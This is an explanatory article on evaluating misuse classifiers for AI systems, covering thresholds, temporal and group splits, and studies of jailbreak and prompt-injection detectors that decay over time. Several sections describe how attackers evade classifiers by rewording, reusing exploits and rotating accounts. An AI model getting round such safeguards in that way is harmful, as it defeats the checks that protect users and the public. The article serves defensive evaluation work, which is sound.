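# How to evaluate misuse classifiers: temporal splits, rare-class sampling and clustered attempts

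## What does a misuse classifier decide, and what is its accuracy measured on?

A misuse classifier is a model that scores requests to an AI system for harmful intent or content and flags those that score above a threshold. Companies that offer large language models run such classifiers mostly in areas where a model's help could do serious damage, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares a classifier that the AI company Anthropic built with the US Department of Energy to a spam filter, which does much the same job for email.

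Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but people get around that training with jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sent jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons to a version of Anthropic's model Claude. Refusal training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs raised that to over 95%.

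An input classifier checks a request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Many systems run both. The request often includes more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks on Fable 5 run on every request and also cover files, search results and stored memory. By default, a blocked request goes to a less capable model. In a post on the same model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as further layers, so a request that passes the classifier may still be noticed.

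### From a score to a decision

For each request *x* the classifier outputs a score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1, with higher values for requests more likely to be harmful. In the simplest design the operator picks one threshold τ and blocks the request when *s(x)* > τ. Many systems use two thresholds instead. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the rule in this form:

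- allow the request if *s(x)* ≤ τ₁
- refer it for a second look if τ₁ < *s(x)* < τ₂
- flag it if *s(x)* ≥ τ₂

In their system, a larger language model reviews the referred cases, but other systems could use a human reviewer. Referring about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either model alone, although the error bars were wide.

When a classifier has two stages, it matters whether an evaluation counts flags from the first stage or from the whole system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on live traffic, in which a first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The whole system refused 0.05% of queries, or about one for every 110 escalations. A false positive at the first stage mainly uses extra compute, while a false positive from the whole system annoys a user by refusing a harmless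 query.

The threshold is a policy choice, and the same model can look cautious or lax depending on where the operator sets it. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype instead favoured catching attacks. It held up well against thousands of hours of them, but it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so its robustness figures describe a system that was impractical to deploy. Leaving the threshold at its default can also flag too much. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied a related task, catching attacks hidden in the text that software tools return to a model. It found that a standard detector at its default setting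 would send 315,000 of every million items to a second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each.

### The main types

Three types of classifier were in use in 2025 and 2026.

- A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that a developer has trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.
- A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the request together with written instructions and returns a verdict.
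- A probe is a very small classifier, sometimes a single linear function, that reads the activations of the guarded model (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the text) and so adds almost no cost.

The type of classifier affects what an evaluator can measure. Fine-tuned classifiers and probes give a continuous score, so an evaluator can compare two of them at the same false positive rate. A prompted model often gives only a yes or no, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) points out that this limits each version of its prompted judge to one operating point. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can still get a continuous score. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the probability that the prompted model assigned to "harmful".

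### The four counts

Once the threshold is fixed, every request falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful or harmless and whether the classifier flags or passes it. In an invented example, ten million requests arrive, of which 1,500 are harmful. The classifier flags 10,000, and 1,000 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 (true positives, TP) | 9,000 (false positives, FP) | 10,000 |
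| Passed | 500 (false negatives, FN) | 9,989,500 (true negatives, TN) | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 9,998,500 | 10,000,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all requests that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 0.015% |
| Recall | share of harmful requests that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 66.7% |
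| False-positive rate | share of harmless requests that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.09% |
| Precision | share of flagged requests that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 10% |
| Accuracy | share of all requests that land on the correct side | (TP + TN) / all | 99.9% |

The miss rate is one minus recall, here 33.3%. Accuracy is nearly useless at this prevalence, because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.985%, higher than the one in the table. Recall also means little by itself. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports on an off-the-shelf detector that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

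Companies often publish a flag rate or refusal rate for live traffic, which is the share of all requests that the classifier stops (0.1% in the example). When harm is this rare, the flag rate is very close to the false-positive rate and gives almost no information about recall. The operator of a real system can review the 10,000 flagged requests and find the 1,000 harmful ones, but the 500 misses are among 9.99 million passed requests that nobody has labelled.

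Filling in the table also requires deciding which requests count as harmful. Anthropic's cyber post sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifier it describes deliberately blocks a large fraction of the low-risk dual use group as a "safety margin". An auditor can label that group harmless and count those blocks as errors, or label it harmful and count them as successes. Neither choice is wrong, but they will produce quite different precision figures for the same classifier.

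### Population, period and unit

Every accuracy figure describes some population of requests, over some period, counted in some unit. Test accuracy indicates how well a classifier will do in deployment only if the test set is representative, in all three respects, of the requests the classifier will receive.

A misuse classifier's error rates depend on the prompts it is tested on. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe, at one threshold, on several sets of prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Calculating a single false-positive rate for this probe requires deciding how much of each kind of prompt real traffic contains.

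Anthropic reported that its nuclear classifier had a 94.8% detection rate, zero false positives and 96.2% accuracy in preliminary testing. These figures are enough to work out *h*, the harmful share of the test prompts. With no false positives, accuracy is 1 − 0.052*h*, and setting that equal to 0.962 gives *h* ≈ 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that, by the company's account, there were "more than 300" prompts, all synthetic to protect users' privacy. If the total was just over 300, perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, yet it would produce 100,000 false flags on ten million harmless requests. The absence of false positives is encouraging, but the test is too small to show whether the classifier would flag more harmless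 requests in live traffic than reviewers could handle. Anthropic later ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, which it called "more complex and surprising" than the test data. It judged that the classifier still performed well, but gave no rates.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the test period, because both the traffic and the classifier change over time. Some of the nuclear classifier's false flags came when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and a test set from a quieter month would have contained few such conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 classifier update that cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. A false-positive rate measured in July is therefore for the version before the update.

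The unit is the least obvious of the three. An *attempt* is one harmful request, whether or not it succeeds. An *account* is everything that one registered user sends. A *campaign* is a set of attempts that share an operator, a template or a goal, and it may run across many accounts. Providers act at each of these levels. They block individual requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a more conservative refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk. That decision applies to an account, so a mistake affects more than one of the user's requests. Anthropic found that reviewing flagged conversations together cleared up the false flags about the Middle East, because the group supplied context that a single conversation lacked.

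Changing the unit can turn a poor figure into a good one or the reverse. Suppose an operator sends ten harmful requests to the classifier in the example, which has a recall of two thirds, and that it flags or misses each request independently (an unrealistic assumption). It has a 99.998% chance of flagging at least one request, which is excellent if a single flag triggers an investigation. It has only a 1.7% chance of flagging all ten, which is bad if the attacker needs just one answer.

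That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts in one campaign tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 900 of the 1,500 harmful requests came from one operator resending one template, and the classifier caught all 900 but only 100 of the other 600. Its overall recall would still be 66.7%, but its recall on requests from everyone else would be only 16.7%.

Sharma and colleagues invited people, called red-teamers, to attack the system and asked each to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. Under the stricter grading, no single report answered more than five questions, but the best red-teamer answered six across all their reports. Pooling each person's reports is the fairer test of what a determined person could learn, since an attacker can combine tricks.

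Comparisons between papers go wrong when population, period and unit all change at once. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier system. The 0.05% is a share of queries in traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals, in percentage points, over a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations with an older model, or about 19 conversations. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a more than sevenfold improvement. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the older two-classifier design, with thresholds they set themselves, and it refused 0.073% of production queries. On that comparison, the newer system refuses about a third fewer queries. Its larger gains were in needing less compute and resisting attacks.

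Test sets for misuse classifiers commonly fail to represent deployment in three ways. They are not separated from the training data by time, so the classifier learns from some requests that are newer than those it is tested on. They contain a much higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic does, which inflates precision and changes what an accuracy figure means. They also count copies of one attack as separate evidence, so a set with thousands of harmful items may contain only a handful of distinct attacks.

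## How much worse do classifiers do on later requests than on a random holdout?

A holdout is the part of a labelled dataset that a developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Developers usually choose it at random, training on perhaps 80% of the requests and testing on the rest. If the data run from January to December, both parts contain requests from every month. The developer then tests the classifier on June requests after training it on other requests from June and later months, which would not have been available for training a classifier deployed at the start of June.

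The extra training data help a lot because attackers copy one another. Suppose five people send the same new jailbreak template in June, each with small changes. If one of the five is in a random 20% test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%. So a random holdout mostly measures how well the classifier recognises templates it has seen. Keeping all copies of a template on the same side of the split prevents this leak, but the classifier would still have trained on other attacks, news events and slang from that June.

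The effect on the miss rate is easy to write down. Let ν be the share of later attacks that use techniques absent from the training data, and let *m*ₒ and *m*ₙ be the miss rates on old and new techniques. After deployment the miss rate is

*m* = (1 − ν)*m*ₒ + ν*m*ₙ

With invented values of 1% for *m*ₒ, 40% for *m*ₙ and 10% for ν, the miss rate is 4.9%, while a random holdout, where ν is close to zero, would show about 1%. ν tends to grow with time since training, so the gap depends on how long after training the test requests were sent. Published gaps range from a few percentage points of recall over nine months to more than half of a classifier's score over two years.

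### Running a temporal test

A temporal split puts every test item after every training item. To run one properly, an evaluator has to pick a past date and build the classifier using only what existed then.

1. Choose a cut date and train only on requests that arrived before it. The timestamp should be when the request arrived, since someone may have added it to a dataset months later. If the classifier builds on a pretrained language model, that model should also predate the cut, because later text may include public discussion of later attacks.
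2. Leave a gap as long as the delay in obtaining labels. If reviewers need 30 days to confirm that a request was harmful, a classifier that goes live on 1 June can learn only from requests up to about 1 May.
3. Set the threshold on labelled data from before the cut, ideally the most recent slice, and freeze it.
4. Test the frozen classifier on successive later windows, such as June, July and August, and report recall and the false-positive rate for each one.
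5. Move the cut forward, retrain and repeat.

The right length for the gap depends on where the labels come from. A reviewer might judge a flagged prompt within a day, whereas investigators who uncover a campaign months later will relabel requests that had looked harmless. One fixed gap suits neither case well. If the operator logs the date of each label, the evaluator can instead train on exactly the labels that existed on the cut date. The test windows, however, should be old enough for their labels to have settled.

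Evaluators can also easily change a frozen threshold without noticing. Researchers often report recall "at a 0.1% false-positive rate", and they may get that figure by finding the threshold that flags 0.1% of the harmless *test* requests. Suppose an operator chose a threshold in May that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and by September harmless traffic has changed so that the same threshold flags 0.3%. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold to get back to 0.1% will report a recall that no deployed system had, and will hide the fact that the false-positive rate has tripled.

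### Where the method comes from

The procedure took shape in research on Android malware, where published classifiers had reached scores that made the problem look nearly solved. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic test sets had inflated those scores, and proposed three constraints on any test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app. (Earlier researchers had already proposed this one.)
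- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test set must match the share in the wild, which they set at 10% for Android after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

The second constraint is there because a classifier given old malware and new harmless apps can tell them apart by their Android version, without learning to recognize malicious behavior. The third is there because too much malware in the test set inflates precision.

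The first version of *TESSERACT* used a dataset of 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Its random test was ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Its temporal test trained classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in an extended version with the same title. Both versions score classifiers by *F*₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

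| Data | Classifier | *F*₁, random split | *F*₁, later apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Drebin (linear model) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid (random forest) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2014–2018 | DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

These figures are old, and they concern programs rather than prompts. But the class ratio was realistic in every row, so the whole difference between the two columns comes from the timing of the split.

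To compare classifiers that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues defined a measure called area under time, or AUT. If *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score in test window *k*, and there are *N* windows, then

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

This is the average height of the curve that joins the monthly scores. With invented scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 over four months, the three midpoints are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.5, and their average, the AUT, is about 0.58. Any metric can serve as *f*, and it helps to compute AUT separately for precision and recall. Over the two test years, Drebin had an AUT of 0.75 for precision but only 0.48 for recall, and MaMaDroid had 0.77 and 0.20. The old classifiers mostly failed by missing new malware, and what they did flag was still usually malicious. If misuse classifiers age in the same way, an operator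 who reviews only flagged requests would see little change even as the classifier missed more misuse.

An average over several years hides large changes within that period. Kan and colleagues also computed AUT by quarter. Drebin scored 0.75 in the first three months after training, 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 in the second-to-last quarter and 0.14 in the last. Because decay is this uneven, an auditor couldn't extrapolate it from the first few months. Kan and colleagues report that drift is weaker in two other kinds of malware, Windows programs and PDF files, so losses of this size may not occur in other fields.

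The Android experiments had a timing flaw of their own because they left no time between the training and test periods for labels to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and they ended their dataset in 2016 partly so that its labels would be reliable. But their training data run to December 2014 and their test begins in January 2015. A developer training a classifier at that date would have had unsettled labels for much of 2014, so the classifier might have done somewhat worse than even the temporal test suggests.

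### A jailbreak detector over ten months

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a test much closer to misuse detection. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated between February and December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a set of logged conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from posts on Discord, Reddit and similar sites, which the researchers checked by hand.

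The other 3,000 are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. From 188 archived snapshots, the researchers extracted 76 exploits, which are reusable jailbreak wordings with a slot for a harmful request. They then drew ten exploits for each day, using a simple model of two kinds of user. On average, half of the draws represent novices, who choose an exploit with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The rest represent experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast an exploit's net votes are rising.

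In a hypothetical example, exploit A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while exploit B has 100 and gains nine. A novice picks A 75% of the time and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time, so A makes up 42.5% of the day's picks on average. The researchers completed each prompt by filling its slot with a different harmful request.

They trained a detector, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month and did not update it. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. They also tried retraining every week, either with human labels for every prompt or with the detector's own labels. The table gives miss rates over the whole test period, with intervals computed from ten training runs.

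| Detector | Miss rate at 1% false positives | Miss rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on first month only | 2.0% ± 2.0 | 4.2% ± 2.0 |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | 0.2% ± 0.03 | 0.3% ± 0.03 |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.2% ± 0.04 | 0.3% ± 0.06 |

Retraining clearly helps at the stricter setting. At the looser setting, the benefit is much less certain because the interval for the frozen detector reaches zero. The intervals cover only the randomness of training, not how the result might have differed if other attacks had become popular in 2023. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% has no interval because the researchers repeated only the experiments in the table.

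Piet and colleagues did not run a random holdout over all ten months, so their result doesn't directly measure how much a random split overstates a detector's performance. The version retrained weekly is probably the nearest substitute, because it has always seen recent attacks. In the final month, recall was 94.5% for the frozen detector and 99.7% for the retrained one, so the frozen detector missed about 18 times as many attacks.

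### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones, which is a little surprising. Each week, the researchers used the current detector to label the new prompts, added them to the training set as if the labels were correct, and retrained the detector on all the data so far. This works if a new exploit is similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise it. The detector can then learn what is new in that exploit before the next change arrives.

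The method stopped working reliably when the researchers started with only one week of human labels. The self-labelling detector could no longer reach a 0.1% false-positive rate. At a 0.3% false-positive rate, recall was 97.3% with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly and 95.5% with bimonthly, against 95.5% for the frozen detector. At 1%, all three schedules did worse than the frozen detector (97.5%, 96.7% and 96.3%, against 98.0%). With human labels, recall stayed at 99.6% or above throughout. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise, but the pattern fits the worry that a detector trained on its own mistakes will repeat them.

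Retraining on only the half of the data with the most uncertain scores, to save money, also backfired. Recall at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Uncertain prompts are the riskiest to learn from when the detector labels them, though they are the most useful when a person does. In the Android work, Pendlebury and colleagues added true labels for just the most uncertain 1% of apps each month, 709 apps in all, and Drebin's AUT for *F*₁ rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it only to 0.82.

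Self-labelling offers little protection against a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that generate jailbreak text by search and are absent from their dataset. It caught 9% and 12% of them, respectively. If such prompts had arrived in live traffic, the detector would have labelled roughly nine in ten as benign and then trained on those labels.

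For such cases the researchers built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. It replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with each of ten others and checks whether a language model answers them. This caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts, and its performance on the main dataset stayed constant over time. However, it caught only 81.5% of jailbreak attempts in that dataset at a 1% false-positive rate, so it works better for finding new attacks for people to label than as a replacement for the first detector.

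### How far to trust the jailbreak figures

Most of the attack stream is simulated from how popular each exploit was. Votes on a website are some evidence of what people used, but the simulation also assumes an even split between novices and experienced users and a steady ten attacks a day. It introduces each exploit only on the day it gained the most votes, ignoring any earlier use. To keep the timeline consistent, the researchers removed 18 forum prompts that contained an exploit before that day. Use of a real exploit probably starts slowly, which would give a retrained detector some early examples to learn from or misclassify.

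Many exploits also appear on both sides of the cut. Net votes accumulate, so an exploit that was popular in March can still make up a good part of the novice draws in December. The 5.5% miss rate is therefore an average over old and new exploits. An auditor would want the rate on new exploits alone, but Piet and colleagues do not report it. Suppose the detector still missed only 0.2% of attacks that used old exploits. By the formula for *m*, it missed 10.8% of attacks that used new exploits if those were half of the last month's attacks, and 53% if they were a tenth.

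Two features of the study would tend to make the measured drift too small. First, the harmful requests inside the prompts don't drift, because the researchers assigned them at random from a fixed pool. A December jailbreak contains the same sort of request as a February one, so if the detector relies partly on the request, which seems likely, part of the detection task stays easy for the whole ten months. Second, Meta released the base model, Llama 3.2, in 2024, after every attack in the dataset, so its pretraining text may have included public discussion of those attacks.

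The assumption about attackers probably matters more. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to get around it. The exploits of 2023 changed for other reasons, such as chatbot developers training their models to refuse the older ones. Once a provider uses a classifier to block requests, users can see which of their requests fail, and determined users will keep rewording until something passes. Drift could then be much faster than 5 percentage points in nine months, possibly too fast for self-labelling to work.

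The thresholds appear to come from the test scores, because the paper gives recall at fixed false-positive rates and describes no separate data for choosing them. If so, the comparison between detectors is still fair, since every threshold was chosen the same way, but the recall figures show what each detector could have achieved with a threshold chosen in hindsight. A 0.1% false-positive rate also allows only about 20 false positives across all 19,650 benign prompts, so a few unusual conversations can shift the threshold.

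The dataset is also narrow. It covers single prompts from 2023, mostly human-written, with jailbreaks that work for any request. It leaves out attacks spread over several messages or tailored to one goal. It also labels a harmful request as benign if the request uses no jailbreak, whereas a misuse classifier should flag it. The study is good evidence that a frozen detector can get worse within months, but 5.5% would be a poor forecast for a classifier running in 2026.

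### Are later requests simply harder?

A classifier may do worse on later requests because its training data is out of date, or because those requests are harder even for a classifier trained on recent examples. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator can test two classifiers on the same later requests, one trained only on earlier data and the other on data from all periods. If the second does much better, the age of the training data is the likely cause.

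*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison on six tasks, none of them about misuse. The table shows five. Scores are the percentage of correct predictions, except for hospital deaths, which uses AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Items from the training period | Later items, trained on earlier data | Later items, trained on all periods |
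|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |

For news headlines, the total drop is 9.0 points. Training on all periods recovers 7.7 of them, so harder headlines can explain at most 1.3. For readmission, training on all periods gave a slightly lower score on the later patients, although results varied by about 3.5 points between runs. Later readmissions seem to have been harder to predict. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the drop on any of their tasks, which is too strong a claim for readmission.

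There are some reasons to discount the other rows a little. Merging all periods may also give the model more training data, which could help by itself. It is unclear from the description whether the merged training set excluded the test items. If it didn't, memorisation would raise the last column. The study's average drop of 20% also can't be taken as typical, because the researchers selected datasets that showed a substantial drop and then chose the cut date that made it largest.

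The same comparison works with a series of cuts. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on data up to successive dates and tested each one on every period, using school yearbook photographs, Amazon reviews and research papers. The results form a grid in which *M*ᵢⱼ is the score of the model trained up to period *i* and tested on period *j*. Comparing scores for one model across test periods mixes drift with difficulty. Comparing different models on one test period holds difficulty fixed. If a classifier trained to March catches 90% of September's attacks and one trained to August catches 97% of the same attacks, September being a hard month can't explain the 7 points. (The later classifier has usually seen more data too, so a careful evaluator would keep the training sets the same size.)

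Holzinger and Colletti summarise each grid by a "decay" score, the average on the training period minus the average on all later ones. Since the score averages over different test periods, it doesn't separate drift from difficulty. Their convolutional networks lost about 14 points of accuracy on the yearbook photographs, while most models lost only about 3 points of AUC on the research papers. They suggest that RoBERTa, the pretrained language model beneath the text classifiers, had already learned the vocabulary. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and the papers run from 2000 to 2025, so a classifier with a 2010 cut date benefited somewhat from pretraining on later text.

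### Why one cut date is not enough

A test window with 10,000 attacks gives a precise figure for that window, but only one observation of drift, because all the attacks come from the same period, with the same new exploits and news. If one exploit had spread a month later, the result could have been quite different. The jailbreak study ran its frozen detector from one start date through one nine-month period, so it gives one observation of nine-month drift.

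Suppose that recall at a given age varies between periods with standard deviation σ, that the average recall is *r*, and that each window holds *n* independent attacks. Averaging over *C* independent cuts gives a variance of

[σ² + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*] / *C*

If σ is 3 percentage points, *r* is 95% and *n* is 1,000, one cut has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Using ten times as many attacks would reduce this only to 3.0, while averaging six cuts with 1,000 attacks each would reduce it to 1.3. Real cuts share training data and overlap in time, so adding cuts will help less than this, but it will still help more than adding attacks from the same date.

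Yao and colleagues include a moving-cut procedure that trains a model on data up to each date in turn, tests it on the next few periods, and reports both the average and the worst score. The worst score matters in a misuse audit because an attacker needs only one period in which the classifier performs poorly.

### When a random split is the right choice

Sometimes a classifier is used on data from the same period as its training data. An investigator might label a sample of last year's logs, train a classifier on it and search the rest of the logs for misuse that nobody noticed. A random split correctly estimates recall on those logs, provided that all copies of an attack are on the same side of the split. A temporal split would estimate recall on future requests, which the investigator doesn't need to know.

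Random splits can also help measure the effect of drift. Pendlebury and colleagues accept cross-validation as an estimate of how a classifier would do without drift, as long as the class ratio is realistic and both classes come from the same dates. Comparing that score with the one from a temporal split gives a rough idea of how much performance drops over time. Random splits also suit data with no meaningful order, such as synthetic prompts that a developer generated in one afternoon.

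A random split is a poor way to choose a classifier for long deployment. On a random split of the 2018 Android data, Drebin and a neural network performed about equally well, but over the next two years the neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin 0.58. When Kan and colleagues extended the test to four years, the neural network lost its advantage (0.49 against 0.50), so the better choice depended on how long the developer planned to go without retraining.

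## Which requests should be kept on the same side of the split?

A temporal split keeps later requests out of the training data, but variants of the same request can still end up on both sides. If an operator sends variants of one template from April to July, a cut at 1 June leaves some in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier can do well just by recognising the template. The evaluator can prevent this with a group split, which puts all requests that share an operator, a template or some other source on the same side.

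A random split leaks copies even from very small groups. With a 20% test set, if a test request has just one relative in the dataset, that relative has an 80% chance of being in the training data.

### How large campaigns get

Threat reports from AI developers give some idea of how many requests one operator can send. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the group was working for the Chinese state. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, but did not publish the number of accounts.

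The largest campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In these cases, developers did so without permission and through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect distillation.

| Operator, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Requests | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
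| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days |
| A studio running fake dating profiles | not published | about 2.36 million | 2 weeks |

The company made the attributions and counts itself, and it chose these cases because they were notable, so the typical campaign is probably far smaller. Still, one campaign of this size could supply most of the harmful items in a test set. Its requests can also be very similar. Alibaba's pipeline added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. A classifier that learned to detect only that instruction would score very well on a random holdout of the pipeline's traffic, but would miss requests from an operator who worded it differently.

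Splitting by account would not solve the problem. Zhipu rotated one pipeline's requests through 273 accounts, so a random split that held out 20% of accounts would put about 55 of them in the test set and leave 218 in training. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, and counted each account as one actor. This is convenient for describing which techniques people use, but the number of separate operators could be well below 832.

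People who have never coordinated also produce copies when they reuse public jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues, for example, simulated 3,000 attacks from 76 posted exploits. A random split can put such copies in both the training and test sets, much as it does with coordinated attempts.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* measured how much a classifier's score falls when the evaluator holds out groups, treating each published dataset as a group. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, direct harmful requests, attacks hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary prompts. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious. The classifier is a linear probe on a language model's activations.

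The standard test was five-fold cross-validation on all 18 datasets mixed together. The stricter test, leave-one-dataset-out, trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Two of the datasets ask a model to reveal a password under the same system prompt, so the study merged them, leaving 17 groups.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's pooled AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation with random splits to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Out of 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt, it ranked about 4 wrongly in the first test and about 88 in the second. The reported drops for four models were 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B), 8.4 (Llama-3.1-8B), 15.4 (Qwen-3.5-4B) and 16.5 (Qwen-3.5-2B).

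Six datasets have an official test set, so each allows a comparison. The middle column gives the probe's accuracy after training on other prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
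| Qualifire (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard (manipulated context and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be noise. The other gaps, except Safeguard's, are too large to be explained that way. The random-split scores would have been a poor guide to which datasets would have large drops. Mosscap had the highest random-split score and the second-largest drop. The results also depended heavily on the model. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool outputs, was held out, the probe caught 98.9% of those attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

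A likely reason for the gap is that the probe learns to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so for those the source alone determines the label. In the study, a second classifier trained to guess which dataset a prompt came from was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probe, and 96.6% using a re-encoded version of activations from another layer. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

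This does not prove that recognising datasets causes the drop. The study identified 14 features in the re-encoded activations whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but deleting them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. The gap also still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, where the source doesn't reveal the class.

Seven standard remedies had little effect on the overall leave-one-dataset-out score, changing it by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, training the probe so that a second model could not guess the dataset, and removing the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, so some of what identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify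 an attack. The tuning was not exhaustive, so a better version of one of these methods might do more.

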